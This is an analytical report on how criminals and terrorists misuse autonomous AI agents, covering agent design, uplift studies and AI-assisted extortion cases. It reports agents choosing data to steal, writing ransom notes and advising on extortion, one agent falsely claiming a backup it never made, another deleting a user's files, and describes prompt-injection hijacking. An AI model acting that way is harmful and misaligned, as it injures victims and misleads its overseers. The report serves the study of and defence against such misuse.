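# Criminal and terrorist misuse of autonomous AI agents: planning, coercion and what the operator understands

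## Agents, operators and the people they target

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a phone, a code interpreter or a payment account. Its operator is the person or group that gives it the goal. (Some AI companies instead use "operator" for a business that builds a product on their model.) Most operators use agents for ordinary tasks such as booking a table or clearing an inbox, but a few use them for crimes ranging from fraud and extortion to the preparation of terrorist attacks.

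Unlike older criminal tools, an agent can take a goal stated in one sentence and work out the steps, so a person could in principle direct a crime whose steps they could neither perform nor understand. In *Next-Generation Terrorism*, d'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues (2026) examined whether malicious users turn to agents for ideas, planning or carrying out attacks. They judged the current rate of such use to be low, but forecast that it will rise because terrorists have adopted new technologies before.

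### How an agent works

A typical agent is built around a large language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot. Other software runs the model in a loop. Starting from the operator's goal, the model drafts a plan, picks a step and calls a tool to carry it out. The tool returns an observation, such as the text of a web page, an image of a screen or an error message. The software adds this to the record of the task and runs the model again, and the model continues with the plan or revises it. The loop ends when the model reports that it has reached the goal, when it hits a limit on time or money, or when the agent hands a decision back to the operator. Each step is a sub-action, which the operator may never see.

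In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) described asking Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to order food from a nearby restaurant through the delivery app Zomato. Gemini opened the app and landed on an unrelated screen about dark mode. It left that screen, searched for the restaurant, picked the dish and portion size, and filled the cart, without Siddiqui having to mention any of the screens. It then stopped and left the payment to Siddiqui.

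An agent can perform tasks that a text-only chatbot can only describe. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper on agents that commit crimes through hired people, gives the example of a chatbot that can name the best train from Paris to London and an agent that will also book the ticket. Someone who uses a chatbot's advice to commit a crime still has to understand it, choose among the options and carry out every step, and may make a mistake or decide not to go ahead. Delegating to an agent lets them skip most of that.

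Advice and delegation overlap in practice. Google's app has a switch on its home screen between a chat mode and a task mode, and an agent that leaves the last click to its user hands a small part of the task back. Krook points out that, alongside the operator's instruction, the developer's standing instructions run in the background of each request and set limits on what the agent will do. The company that runs the model, its provider, can usually see what the agent is doing, refuse a request or cut the user off.

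### What ordinary agents can reach

Consumer agents became a mass product in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse helps a person turn a goal into a plan, then works on it on its own, even after the person closes the app. It can open a browser, fill out forms, send email, make purchases and negotiate on the person's behalf. The basic version is free. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Regular use looks smaller, as internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from a few weeks after the launch, showed a little over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week.

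OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, works inside ChatGPT. It launched in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened it to those paying $20, and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and that American subscribers can complete purchases inside ChatGPT after approving them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives domestic examples. In one, a dot finds that a television the user bought has dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request when the user agrees.

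Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Gemini's task mode is now free in six countries. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) lists them as the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. In the US, Gemini also pays by card, takes instructions by text message and phones businesses in all but five states. On Android phones it operates other companies' apps. Siddiqui found 114 of these on Google's list of permitted apps in November, up from six in March, although a few, such as Microsoft Word, do not yet respond to Gemini.

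An agent with a payment card can also hire people to do physical tasks. Krook calls these people taskers: workers who do one piece of a job, often through an online labour platform, and who may not know what the whole job is for. A site called RentAHuman lets agents post the jobs themselves. In one listing from February 2026, an agent wanted someone to meet its user at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Krook takes the site as proof that agents can now act in the physical world through people, but the evidence is weaker than that. Krook also reports that some users call the site a scam and that others post there as a joke. The Pepsi listing shows that an agent can post such a job, but not how often anyone does the work.

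Consumer agents still have limits. Google says its agent makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has warned it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Meta's Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or spends money, which protects users from their own agent but does much less to protect an email's recipient when the user means harm.

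### Misuse, misalignment and hijacking

Krook traces an agent's involvement in a crime to the user's intent, the agent's misalignment or interference by an outsider. Distinguishing these causes is useful because they require different remedies.

Misuse is harm that an agent causes by doing what a malicious operator wants. The agent works as designed, and the problem is the person who set its goal.

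Misalignment is harm caused by an agent doing something its operator did not want. Axios describes a case in which nobody had a bad motive. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it then deleted files from her Mac.

In a hijacking, a third party takes over someone else's agent. The usual method is prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* defines as untrusted text or data entering an AI system with malicious contents intended to override its instructions. Any web page or email an agent reads may contain such text. In such cases the operator is also a victim, or at least a bystander.

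Providers already treat misuse and hijacking as separate problems. Before releasing a tool that lets its model Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in testing that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes two responses. The company developed new ways to detect misuse by its customers, with the option of disabling the tool for accounts that show signs of it. It also added protections for those customers against prompt injection, which outsiders can use to hijack an agent. Limits on an agent's permissions help mainly with misalignment and hijacking, because a malicious operator will grant the agent the permissions it needs.

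### Who the operators are

Some lone offenders want money, some want revenge and some want to carry out an attack for a cause. Each has to supply all the skills that a group could divide among its members, such as writing well, understanding computers and driving, or manage without the ones they lack.

Extortion crews use coercion to get paid, which means they threaten to make victims worse off if they don't comply. They need a way to reach the victim, a threat the victim believes and a way to collect the money, and someone has to spend time on each victim. Extortionists have already used AI agents against organisations whose data they had stolen.

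An organised crime group already has money, members and people willing to use violence, so an agent probably adds less to its abilities than to those of a lone offender. The group wants steady income from several trades at once. It may value an agent more for cheap clerical labour and for putting some distance between its leaders and the act.

Terrorist organisations want followers and political effect, and there is better evidence about what they lack. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo (2026) describes several shortages in the history of jihadist groups in Southeast Asia and beyond, including translation, recruiting labour and technical skill. Aman Abdurrahman, founder of the Indonesian group Jamaah Ansharut Daulah, built his reputation in prison by translating Arabic texts into Indonesian, and groups have since begun to use AI for that work. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member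 of Islamic State, won followers through personal contact on Facebook and Telegram, which is slow and hard to scale. Islamic State's hacking arm of 2016 and 2017 lacked the skill to do much beyond defacing websites and stealing data.

Yeo expects agents to ease the recruiting shortage by finding vulnerable people, approaching them under invented identities and keeping up the conversation. Yeo writes that the use of such a system by lone actors is "no longer merely a theoretical possibility", but says its feasibility depends on agents that can run false accounts and make a credible first approach to a stranger, and reports no case of an agent doing so. Yeo also finds no evidence so far of anyone using even plain chatbots for radicalisation in an organised way.

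Who is targeted depends on the kind of operator. An extortion crew looks for people who can pay and are easy to frighten. A recruiter looks for lonely or angry people, who may mistake the contact for friendship.

### The shop owner

Take an invented case. A gang types one sentence to an agent: make the shop owner pay by Friday. The sentence names a person, a result and a deadline, and it says nothing about means. The agent's plan might come out under headings as plain as these:

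- Find out how to reach the shop owner
- Get in touch and ask for the money
- Follow up until the money arrives
- Report back by Friday

Nothing in that list is a threat. A wholesaler with an unpaid invoice could type the same sentence and get the same plan. Whether the result is a reminder or extortion depends on whether the shop owner owes anything and on the wording of the agent's message, which the gang has left to the agent.

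Suppose the gang's agent threatens the shop owner. This is misuse by the gang, even if no member asked for a threat, because the gang wanted the money and did not care how the agent got it. If the wholesaler's agent sent the same message, it would be misalignment, because the wholesaler wanted a lawful payment. If the wholesaler's agent sent it because of text someone had planted in an email, it would be a hijacking.

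There are four places where the harm in this case could become visible.

| Place | What there is to see | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | One sentence with a demand and a deadline | The gang, the provider |
| The plan | The headings above, if the agent writes them out | The gang if it looks, the provider |
| The single step | A search, a message, a phone call, a request for payment | The provider, the phone, email or payment company, and the owner once a message arrives |
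| The outcome | An owner who has paid, or is afraid, or has gone to the police | The owner, the gang, perhaps the police |

Someone who looks earlier can prevent more harm but has less evidence to go on. When the instruction is given, nobody has been harmed, and a provider that refused every instruction like it would turn away many honest creditors. By the time the outcome is known, there is little doubt, but the owner has already paid or spent the week in fear. The plan and the individual steps fall in between. A detailed enough plan can show where the steps lead before any of them happens. A step is concrete, but whoever examines it may see only that one message or payment.

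A place where harm is visible becomes a checkpoint only if someone there can examine the action and stop it before it takes effect. Muse has something close to this for individual steps. According to Axios, a separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Muse also shows the user a record of everything it has done and plans to do. In the shop owner's case, the gang is the user, so both the approval requests and the record would go to the gang.

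The provider may not always be able to read the user's conversations with the agent either. At the launch, Meta promised a later version of Muse that encrypts the user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds, so Meta cannot read them. The makers of open-weight models cannot see how their models are used, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. The shop owner never sees the instruction or the plan. The owner's first sign is a message or a phone call, and American shops now get innocent calls from agents too.

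## Which skills the operator can do without

The gang in the shop owner's case could have found a phone number and written a threat without help, so an agent would mostly have saved them time. Someone who wants to break into a company's computers but has never written code might get much more from the same agent. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with a tool than with the means they already had.

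Comparing success rates with and without the model matters because most people already have other resources, such as the internet. Suppose 10 in 100 beginners can finish a task with the internet alone, and 15 in 100 can with the internet and an AI model. The model's uplift is five more people in every hundred, or a success rate 1.5 times as high, even if all 15 believe they owe their success to the model.

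### Three forms of uplift

Some offenders use AI to speed up work they already know how to do. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described productivity gains for attackers in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write the code.

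Agents let other operators make things they can describe but could not make themselves.

In the third form, the operator gets a job done that they could not have specified. Unlike someone who asks for a program that locks files, an operator who types "make the shop owner pay by Friday" has named a result without choosing a method, so the agent has to work out what the job is. This form depends most on agents, because a chatbot leaves its user to choose a method and carry it out.

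Greater speed mostly lets existing offenders commit more crimes. The other forms of uplift could also add new offenders.

### The argument from skill

Anthropic concludes from its cases that AI has lowered the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) reaches a similar view of automated hacking tools, which it describes as lowering the skill threshold for attackers. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

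1. Lack of skill holds back many people who would otherwise commit serious crimes.
2. An agent can supply the missing skill.
3. The operator does not need to check the agent's work.
4. So more people can commit serious crimes.

People who argue that an operator can do without a skill usually don't address whether the operator can still check the agent's work. The argument needs that step because an operator who can't tell good work from bad may pay for, rely on or be caught using something that never worked.

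### Whether skill is what holds offenders back

Anthropic supports this premise mostly with historical examples. Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, used to take expertise in encryption and in how Windows works internally. North Korea places workers in remote technology jobs under false identities to earn money for its weapons programmes. It used to train them for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, and Anthropic reasons that this probably limited how many it could deploy.

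The North Korean example is the stronger of the two, because a state that already has the people, the motive and the organisation may well lack only training. Islamic State's hacking arm may also have lacked only training. It had plenty of motive but did little more than deface websites.

The premise that a lack of skill keeps people out of crime is weaker for ransomware. Criminals who can write it have long sold or rented it to those who can't, so anyone with some money could already get it without the skill to write it. People also hold back because they are afraid of prison, don't know how to launder a payment or don't want to hurt anyone. Anthropic's evidence comes from people who used its model for crime, so it can't show how many others were willing to commit these crimes and were stopped only by a lack of skill.

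### The seller of no-code ransomware

The best-documented case of an unskilled operator is a seller in Britain who used Claude to develop, market and distribute ransomware. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. A basic program cost $400, a full kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software $1,200. Anthropic judged that the ransomware was capable, but that the seller could not build or fix its complex parts without Claude.

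This is uplift of the second form. The seller knew what kind of product to ask for and kept directing Claude as the product went from basic encryption to more advanced features, which took much more involvement than giving a single instruction.

Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from requests to Claude, but people tend to ask for help with what they find hard or tedious, so the seller may have known more than the requests suggest. Anthropic also describes the marketing as successful but reports no sales and no victims. The case shows that a person who apparently could not write ransomware could offer some for sale, but not that such a person could extort anyone with it.

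Anthropic banned the account. That may be an effective remedy because this seller, unlike a skilled programmer, apparently could not carry on without a model. But Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, points out that closing accounts does not stop attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

The North Korean workers depended on Claude at least as much. Anthropic found that they seemed unable to write code, fix errors or even communicate professionally without it. In the prompts Anthropic reconstructed, one worker asks how to check whether a programming language is installed, and another asks what a smiley means. Yet the workers passed technical interviews and delivered work that satisfied their employers. Their case is better evidence that a model can make up for missing skill than the ransomware case is, because the employers, and not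 only the offenders, accepted the work.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In its September 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a theft in which AI did much more of the work unattended. The attacker, apparently seeking money, used a group of AI agents to collect thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account, then assembled a system of AI agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. Prewritten playbooks guided the search for weak systems and the collection of credentials. When something went wrong, the agents fixed it without an operator.

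CyberInsider reports that the six hours include building the system as well as running it. Google's researchers were struck by how fast the agents combined existing techniques and how little human input they needed, but saw nothing new in the techniques themselves.

In Google's account, the attacker had already broken in before the agents started, and someone had written playbooks for the agents to follow. An operator who can do both knows a fair amount about the job, so the account doesn't support the idea that a beginner was directing an expert machine. The case is strong evidence that agents can supply labour and solve routine problems, but it gives only weak support to the claim that they can replace the operator's knowledge.

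### A trial with 153 beginners

Case reports leave out people who tried and failed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) included them by running a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. 76 participants could use the internet without AI, and 77 could use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

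Only 4 of 77 people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

The models may still have helped. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Across all the tasks after the first, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a small harm and a large benefit.

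The trial was too small, given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the lower rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but does little to rule out a moderate one.

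Applying the result to later agents takes more care, because the models tested dated from mid-2025 and newer ones are much stronger. The models tested also only gave advice, while the participants did every step by hand. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate for models with added tools or automated laboratory equipment.

The problems in the trial suggest what might change. Models often got genetic sequences wrong and recommended the wrong materials. This is computer work, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make significantly fewer such errors. Other difficulties were manual, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the manual work. An agent that runs on a computer cannot make up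 for a beginner's lack of manual skill unless it can also direct a machine or a skilled person. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which are among the physical and organisational limits a real attacker would face.

### Telling a result from a plausible failure

The trial also bears on whether an operator can skip checking the work. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the right ones.

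Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that an expert can often spot a model's wrong answer, correct it and ask a better question, while a beginner may not know enough to recognise the error or decide what to ask next. This is the verification problem, in which a non-expert cannot tell a working result from a plausible failure. It most affects the people who would gain most from an agent's skill, because they know the least about the job and so are least able to judge how well it was done.

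The ransomware seller probably had this problem. A program that locks files may look finished but have flawed encryption that lets a specialist unlock them for free, or it may fail to unlock them after the victim has paid. Someone who can't build or repair encryption is unlikely to notice either fault. A program with either fault can still do harm, and the second makes it worse for victims, who may lose their files for good even after paying.

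Some offenders don't need to check an agent's work because someone else does it for them. The North Korean workers had employers who reviewed their code and told them what to change. A seller of illegal software will hear from customers if it doesn't work. In other crimes, the operator doesn't need to check because individual failures matter little. If an agent tries a thousand stolen passwords and 950 fail, the thief still has 50 that work. A person planning a single attack with materials that are hard to get can't rely on repeated attempts, and may learn that the plan was bad only when it fails.

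### Agents that test their own work

An agent can also do the checking. It can run a program it has written, read the error message, change the code and try again, which is roughly how the agents in the six-hour theft got past their errors. CyberInsider says Recon, another system from Google's September report, could sort and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Its operator wouldn't have to know how to check them.

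An agent that can test its own work makes up for much of the operator's lack of skill when the tests are quick, inexpensive and hard to misread. Trying a password, for example, shows immediately whether it opens the account. Much computer crime can be tested this way, which helps explain why agents have got further there than in biology.

An agent's testing of its own work helps the operator less where a good test takes expertise to design. The agent may test whether the ransomware locks files but not whether a specialist could unlock them. If it has misunderstood the job, it can build the same mistake into both the work and the test, and then report success. The operator then has to judge the test instead of the work, which can be just as hard.

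Physical work is harder still to test, because someone has to do it and many results take days to appear. Hong and colleagues gave 153 participants clear standards for success, unlimited attempts and, for the DNA they assembled, sequencing results within a day. Only 9 finished the core tasks. A beginner can learn from a good test that something has failed, but may still not know why or may lack the manual skill to do it better.

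### Who has used these tools so far

Since the summer of 2026, would-be attackers have not needed to build a system like the one used in the six-hour theft. ARTEX, released in July, is a free, open-source system for penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission). Vehent describes it as a software layer that directs whatever language model the user connects to it. In the campaigns he reviewed, attackers used known techniques and mid-tier open-weight models. An FBI notice, reported by gHale (2026) in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, dates criminal use of ARTEX to at least August and lists victims in manufacturing, finance, health care, energy and other sectors.

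Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) is the best evidence that agents can work out how to do a job when the operator states only the result. The company gained a view into attackers' control panels and found that attackers could set an objective and leave the agents to find and exploit weaknesses, often with very little human involvement. It also found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, but some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count doesn't measure users' skill. A short instruction doesn't show a lack of skill either, because an expert may give one when it is enough.

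At least some of the users are experienced. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) recounts a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a China-linked group that has been active since 2021 and was breaking into computers for years before ARTEX existed. Over 11 days in October 2026, the group directed ARTEX agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. A human operator steered the agents, which shared information and changed course when blocked. This is uplift of the first kind on a very large scale.

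Google's analysts also worry mainly about speed. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that criminals will "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". In September, the group had not yet seen attackers deploy an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. By November, it had declared that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived (Mancini, 2026, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*). Google said that attackers' systems were now analysing software updates, working out which flaw each one fixed and building an attack on it without human involvement. The level of threat it announced still involves at least one human operator across the attack as a whole, and does not specify how much that person has to know.

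## Coercion by agent: extortion and threats

Agents can now do much of the work of breaking into a company's computers, but an extortionist must also get the victim to pay.

### Threats and baselines

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the most influential modern definition of coercion in a 1969 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out a simplified version. Applied to the gang and the shop owner, the gang coerces the owner if and only if all of these are true:

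1. The gang aims to keep the owner from choosing to hold on to the money.
2. The gang communicates a claim to the owner.
3. According to the claim, if the owner holds on to the money, the gang will do something that makes this less desirable than paying.
4. The owner finds the claim credible.
5. The owner pays.
6. Part of the owner's reason for paying is to make it less likely that the gang will do what it announced.

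When a gang delegates extortion to an AI agent, the gang has the aim, but the agent may write the threat and find whatever makes it credible.

A threat and an offer can have the same form. A robber demanding a wallet and a salesman selling a holiday both say what will happen if the other person doesn't pay. Nozick distinguishes the two by comparing that outcome with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The robber is making a threat because he proposes to leave the victim worse off than the baseline, since people who keep their wallets normally go unharmed. The salesman is only making an offer, because people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one.

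The baseline is harder to identify when normal life is already unjust. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal would prefer. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer later argued for the moral baseline, and added that a threat coerces only if the victim has no reasonable choice but to give in. On his view, a wholesaler with a real unpaid invoice can warn the shop owner of a lawsuit without coercing anyone, because suing over a debt violates none of the owner's rights.

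A false invoice could also get money out of the shop owner, but that would be fraud, because it works by making the owner believe something untrue. An honest argument that the owner should settle a debt is persuasion. Someone who holds the owner down and empties the till uses physical force, and the owner makes no choice. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls Nozick's view the "pressure" approach because it identifies coercion with pressure on another person's will. Older writers such as Thomas Aquinas counted force itself as coercion, and a few recent philosophers still do.

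Under Nozick's fifth condition, a threat that the victim defies is only attempted coercion. Most philosophers who have addressed the point seem to agree. Nobody has reported that a victim paid in the main cases below, so by Nozick's definition they may all have been attempts.

In practice, extortion has five parts:

- Leverage: something the operator can do that the victim badly wants to avoid
- A credible threat: a reason for the victim to believe that the operator will do it
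- A demand: what the victim has to pay or do
- A channel: a way for the two sides to talk
- Collection: a way to receive the money and keep it

Agents have done the most on leverage and the least on collection.

### Stolen files as leverage

The best-documented case is a campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 and tracks as GTG-2002. A criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to steal data for extortion. Anthropic estimates that in a single month the campaign affected at least 17 organisations in government, health care, the emergency services and religion. The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude had copied, rather than locking the victims' files.

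Claude decided how best to get into each network and which data to take. It then sorted the stolen data, pulling out thousands of individual records with addresses, medical details and financial information. The operator had written a file of preferred methods and priorities for Claude to follow. Anthropic describes the file as only a guide, but writing one takes a good deal of knowledge about breaking into networks, as did writing the playbooks in the six-hour theft.

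Data theft becomes coercion only if the thief makes a demand. In another 2025 campaign, spies also used Claude to steal data, but they had good reason to keep the theft secret.

Other extortion crews have kept more of the decisions for themselves. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a server that an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware group had left open to the internet. Affiliates carry out attacks with a group's ransomware, usually for a share of the ransom. This affiliate's agent scouted networks, built tools and kept notes so that each session could continue from the last. A person chose the targets and approved sensitive actions, and the agent had instructions not to test stolen passwords without permission. Most attempts failed, including a search of hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one flaw. The successful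 ones relied on leaked passwords and a single unpatched program.

This division of labour seems to be common. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* reported that ransomware affiliates had targeted an estimated 62 organisations with AI workflows that people approved. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack with signs of a person at the keyboard in some parts and of an agent running in a loop in others. Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies* describes 28 chat sessions between an agent and one or more members of the Aur0ra gang.

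Investigators reconstructed the Rhysida and Aur0ra cases from servers that the criminals had accidentally left exposed. This evidence is unusually direct, but it may overrepresent careless crews. More careful crews could be delegating either more or less to agents without anyone finding out.

### Making the threat credible

Victims have little reason to pay if they doubt that the thief has anything important. In the 17-victim campaign, Claude wrote ransom notes that included each victim's exact financial figures and number of employees, along with threats based on the regulations of its industry. The notes appeared on victims' machines at startup. Writing a frightening note is easy, but finding the right figures in a large pile of stolen documents would take a person a long time.

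Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, thinks the more sophisticated groups benefit most from AI when they use it for extortion. His main example is FulcrumSec, an extortion group that doesn't need AI to break in because it uses simple means, such as passwords its victims have left exposed. In June 2026 it said it had stolen 700,717 files from Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Wegovy. It claimed that a team of AI agents had analysed the company's private AI models, and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work. It first demanded $25 million.

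Those figures come from FulcrumSec itself, which gains from making its haul sound valuable and may exaggerate as part of its extortion. The group also uses AI to write polished reports on its victims, which it gives to journalists and security researchers so that they will add to the pressure.

GuidePoint Security, a company that helps victims of such attacks, believes that another group, DragonForce, uses language models to invent plausible ways to pressure victims. DragonForce has told victims that it has lawyers on its staff, implying that it knows what legal trouble a leak would cause them. A bluff like this can satisfy Nozick's fourth condition, which requires only that the victim find the claim credible.

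### Naming a price and bargaining

Claude also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and Anthropic says some demands went higher. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew if victims delayed. Anthropic doesn't report what happened after the notes went out.

Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reports that Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a major Israeli company, including bank details and personal information about its executives. The hackers asked an AI agent how much the company could afford to pay. It answered about $500,000 and helped draft the extortion demand.

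The company's representative replied that his manager would never approve that amount, and that experts put the usual cost of such an attack at $60,000 to $80,000. The hackers gave this reply to the agent, which took it as a sign that the company was willing to negotiate and advised them to present the ransom as insurance against the damage a leak would cause.

The advice changes the baseline for judging the thieves' offer. Once thieves hold a company's files, the company may expect them to publish, so a promise of silence can look like an offer of protection. It is still a threat when compared with what should have happened, which is that nobody stole the files. Unlike real insurers, the thieves caused the danger they are offering protection against.

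In both published accounts, a person passed the messages to the agent and decided whether to take its advice, although some headlines described the AI as conducting the negotiations. NEWSru.co.il's *Российский хакер поручил ИИ взломать сеть израильской компании* (2026) describes a single hacker, while the other account describes a group. The NEWSru.co.il account adds that the company's name and the outcome of the negotiations are not public. Both accounts draw on a television report about an investigation by Gambit Security, an Israeli company that sells protection against such attacks and also uncovered the Aur0ra case. Neither the victim nor the police have publicly confirmed the details.

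Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* (2025) reports that a ransomware group called Global Group used a chatbot to negotiate with its victims. The chatbot made threats and raised its demands. Transcripts reviewed by the security company Picus show demands of upward of $1 million at a time. People could still check the chatbot's messages and set the deadlines. It was only a chatbot and had no part in the theft, but the case shows that a gang can hand over communication with victims to AI, as well as the demand itself.

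### Collecting the money

The extortion operation that came closest to running without people failed at the payment stage. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the attack, which the security company Sysdig believes is the first extortion operation that a language model carried out from end to end. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator. The agent broke into a server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and other secrets, and used that server to attack a separate database server, the real target. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. It then deleted whole databases.

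Clark's evidence that a model was in charge is fairly strong. The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, full of comments explaining its choices, such as which databases would bring the best return. After one failed login, it diagnosed the fault and sent a 15-line correction within 31 seconds, faster than a person plausibly could.

There is less evidence about what people did beforehand. The agent got into the database server with an administrator's credentials, and Clark doesn't know where they came from. Sysdig also couldn't see the operator's instructions. In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes the agent as autonomous "after initial deployment". This is a safer description than "end to end", because somebody set the agent up and may also have picked the target and obtained the credentials.

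The agent generated an encryption key and displayed it once, but did not save it or send it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The agent also claimed to have backed up the databases before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

The Bitcoin address was just as odd. Bitcoin's developer documentation uses it as an example, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. If so, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoins over 737 transactions, so the operator may have controlled it. Clark can't tell which explanation is right.

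Uren calls the money side of JADEPUFFER "half-baked" and sees the same weakness in earlier cases. One hacker used several language models to break into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. Another, in Ethiopia, broke into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. Both struggled to make money from the access.

JADEPUFFER's operator may also have had the verification problem. The agent could test its logins immediately, but whether a victim will pay and the money will arrive depends on other people and becomes clear only later. An operator who could read the code might have noticed the missing key. The demand was also closer to fraud than to ordinary coercion, because the victim would have paid for an impossible recovery.

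Theft avoids most of these difficulties because the victim doesn't have to agree to anything. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, describes agents that attacked hundreds of online shops almost unattended. In six days in September 2026, the operator launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies. The agents took the details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards from two of those companies, though the operator still had to sell or use the cards.

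### Too busy to take a ransom

If agents make break-ins easier, the work that people still do may become the main limit on extortion. Suppose a crew can bargain with five victims a month, and agents raise the number it breaks into from five to fifty. The crew can concentrate on the five richest victims, but the other 45 have to wait until it hires more negotiators or automates the bargaining, so its income won't rise tenfold.

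Something like this may already have happened. A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), describes an American company that gave in to a ransomware gang and tried to pay. The gang replied "We are too busy currently" and asked the company to wait until the gang had capacity.

The story comes from Guy Segal, the chief executive of Sygnia, a company that helps hacked organisations. Sygnia had itself been too busy to take the victim on, so Segal may have heard the story second-hand. Nobody has named the gang or established what it was busy with. It might have been short of negotiators, had trouble with its payment arrangements, or wanted to frighten the victim a little longer.

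The wider figures support a surge in attacks more strongly than a shortage of criminals. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance companies, and most reported dramatic increases in attacks in October 2026. Many put the rise at 30% to 100% compared with a year earlier or the rest of 2026. Cisco's caseload was more than double its average for the year, and Sygnia counted three times as many attacks as in the previous October.

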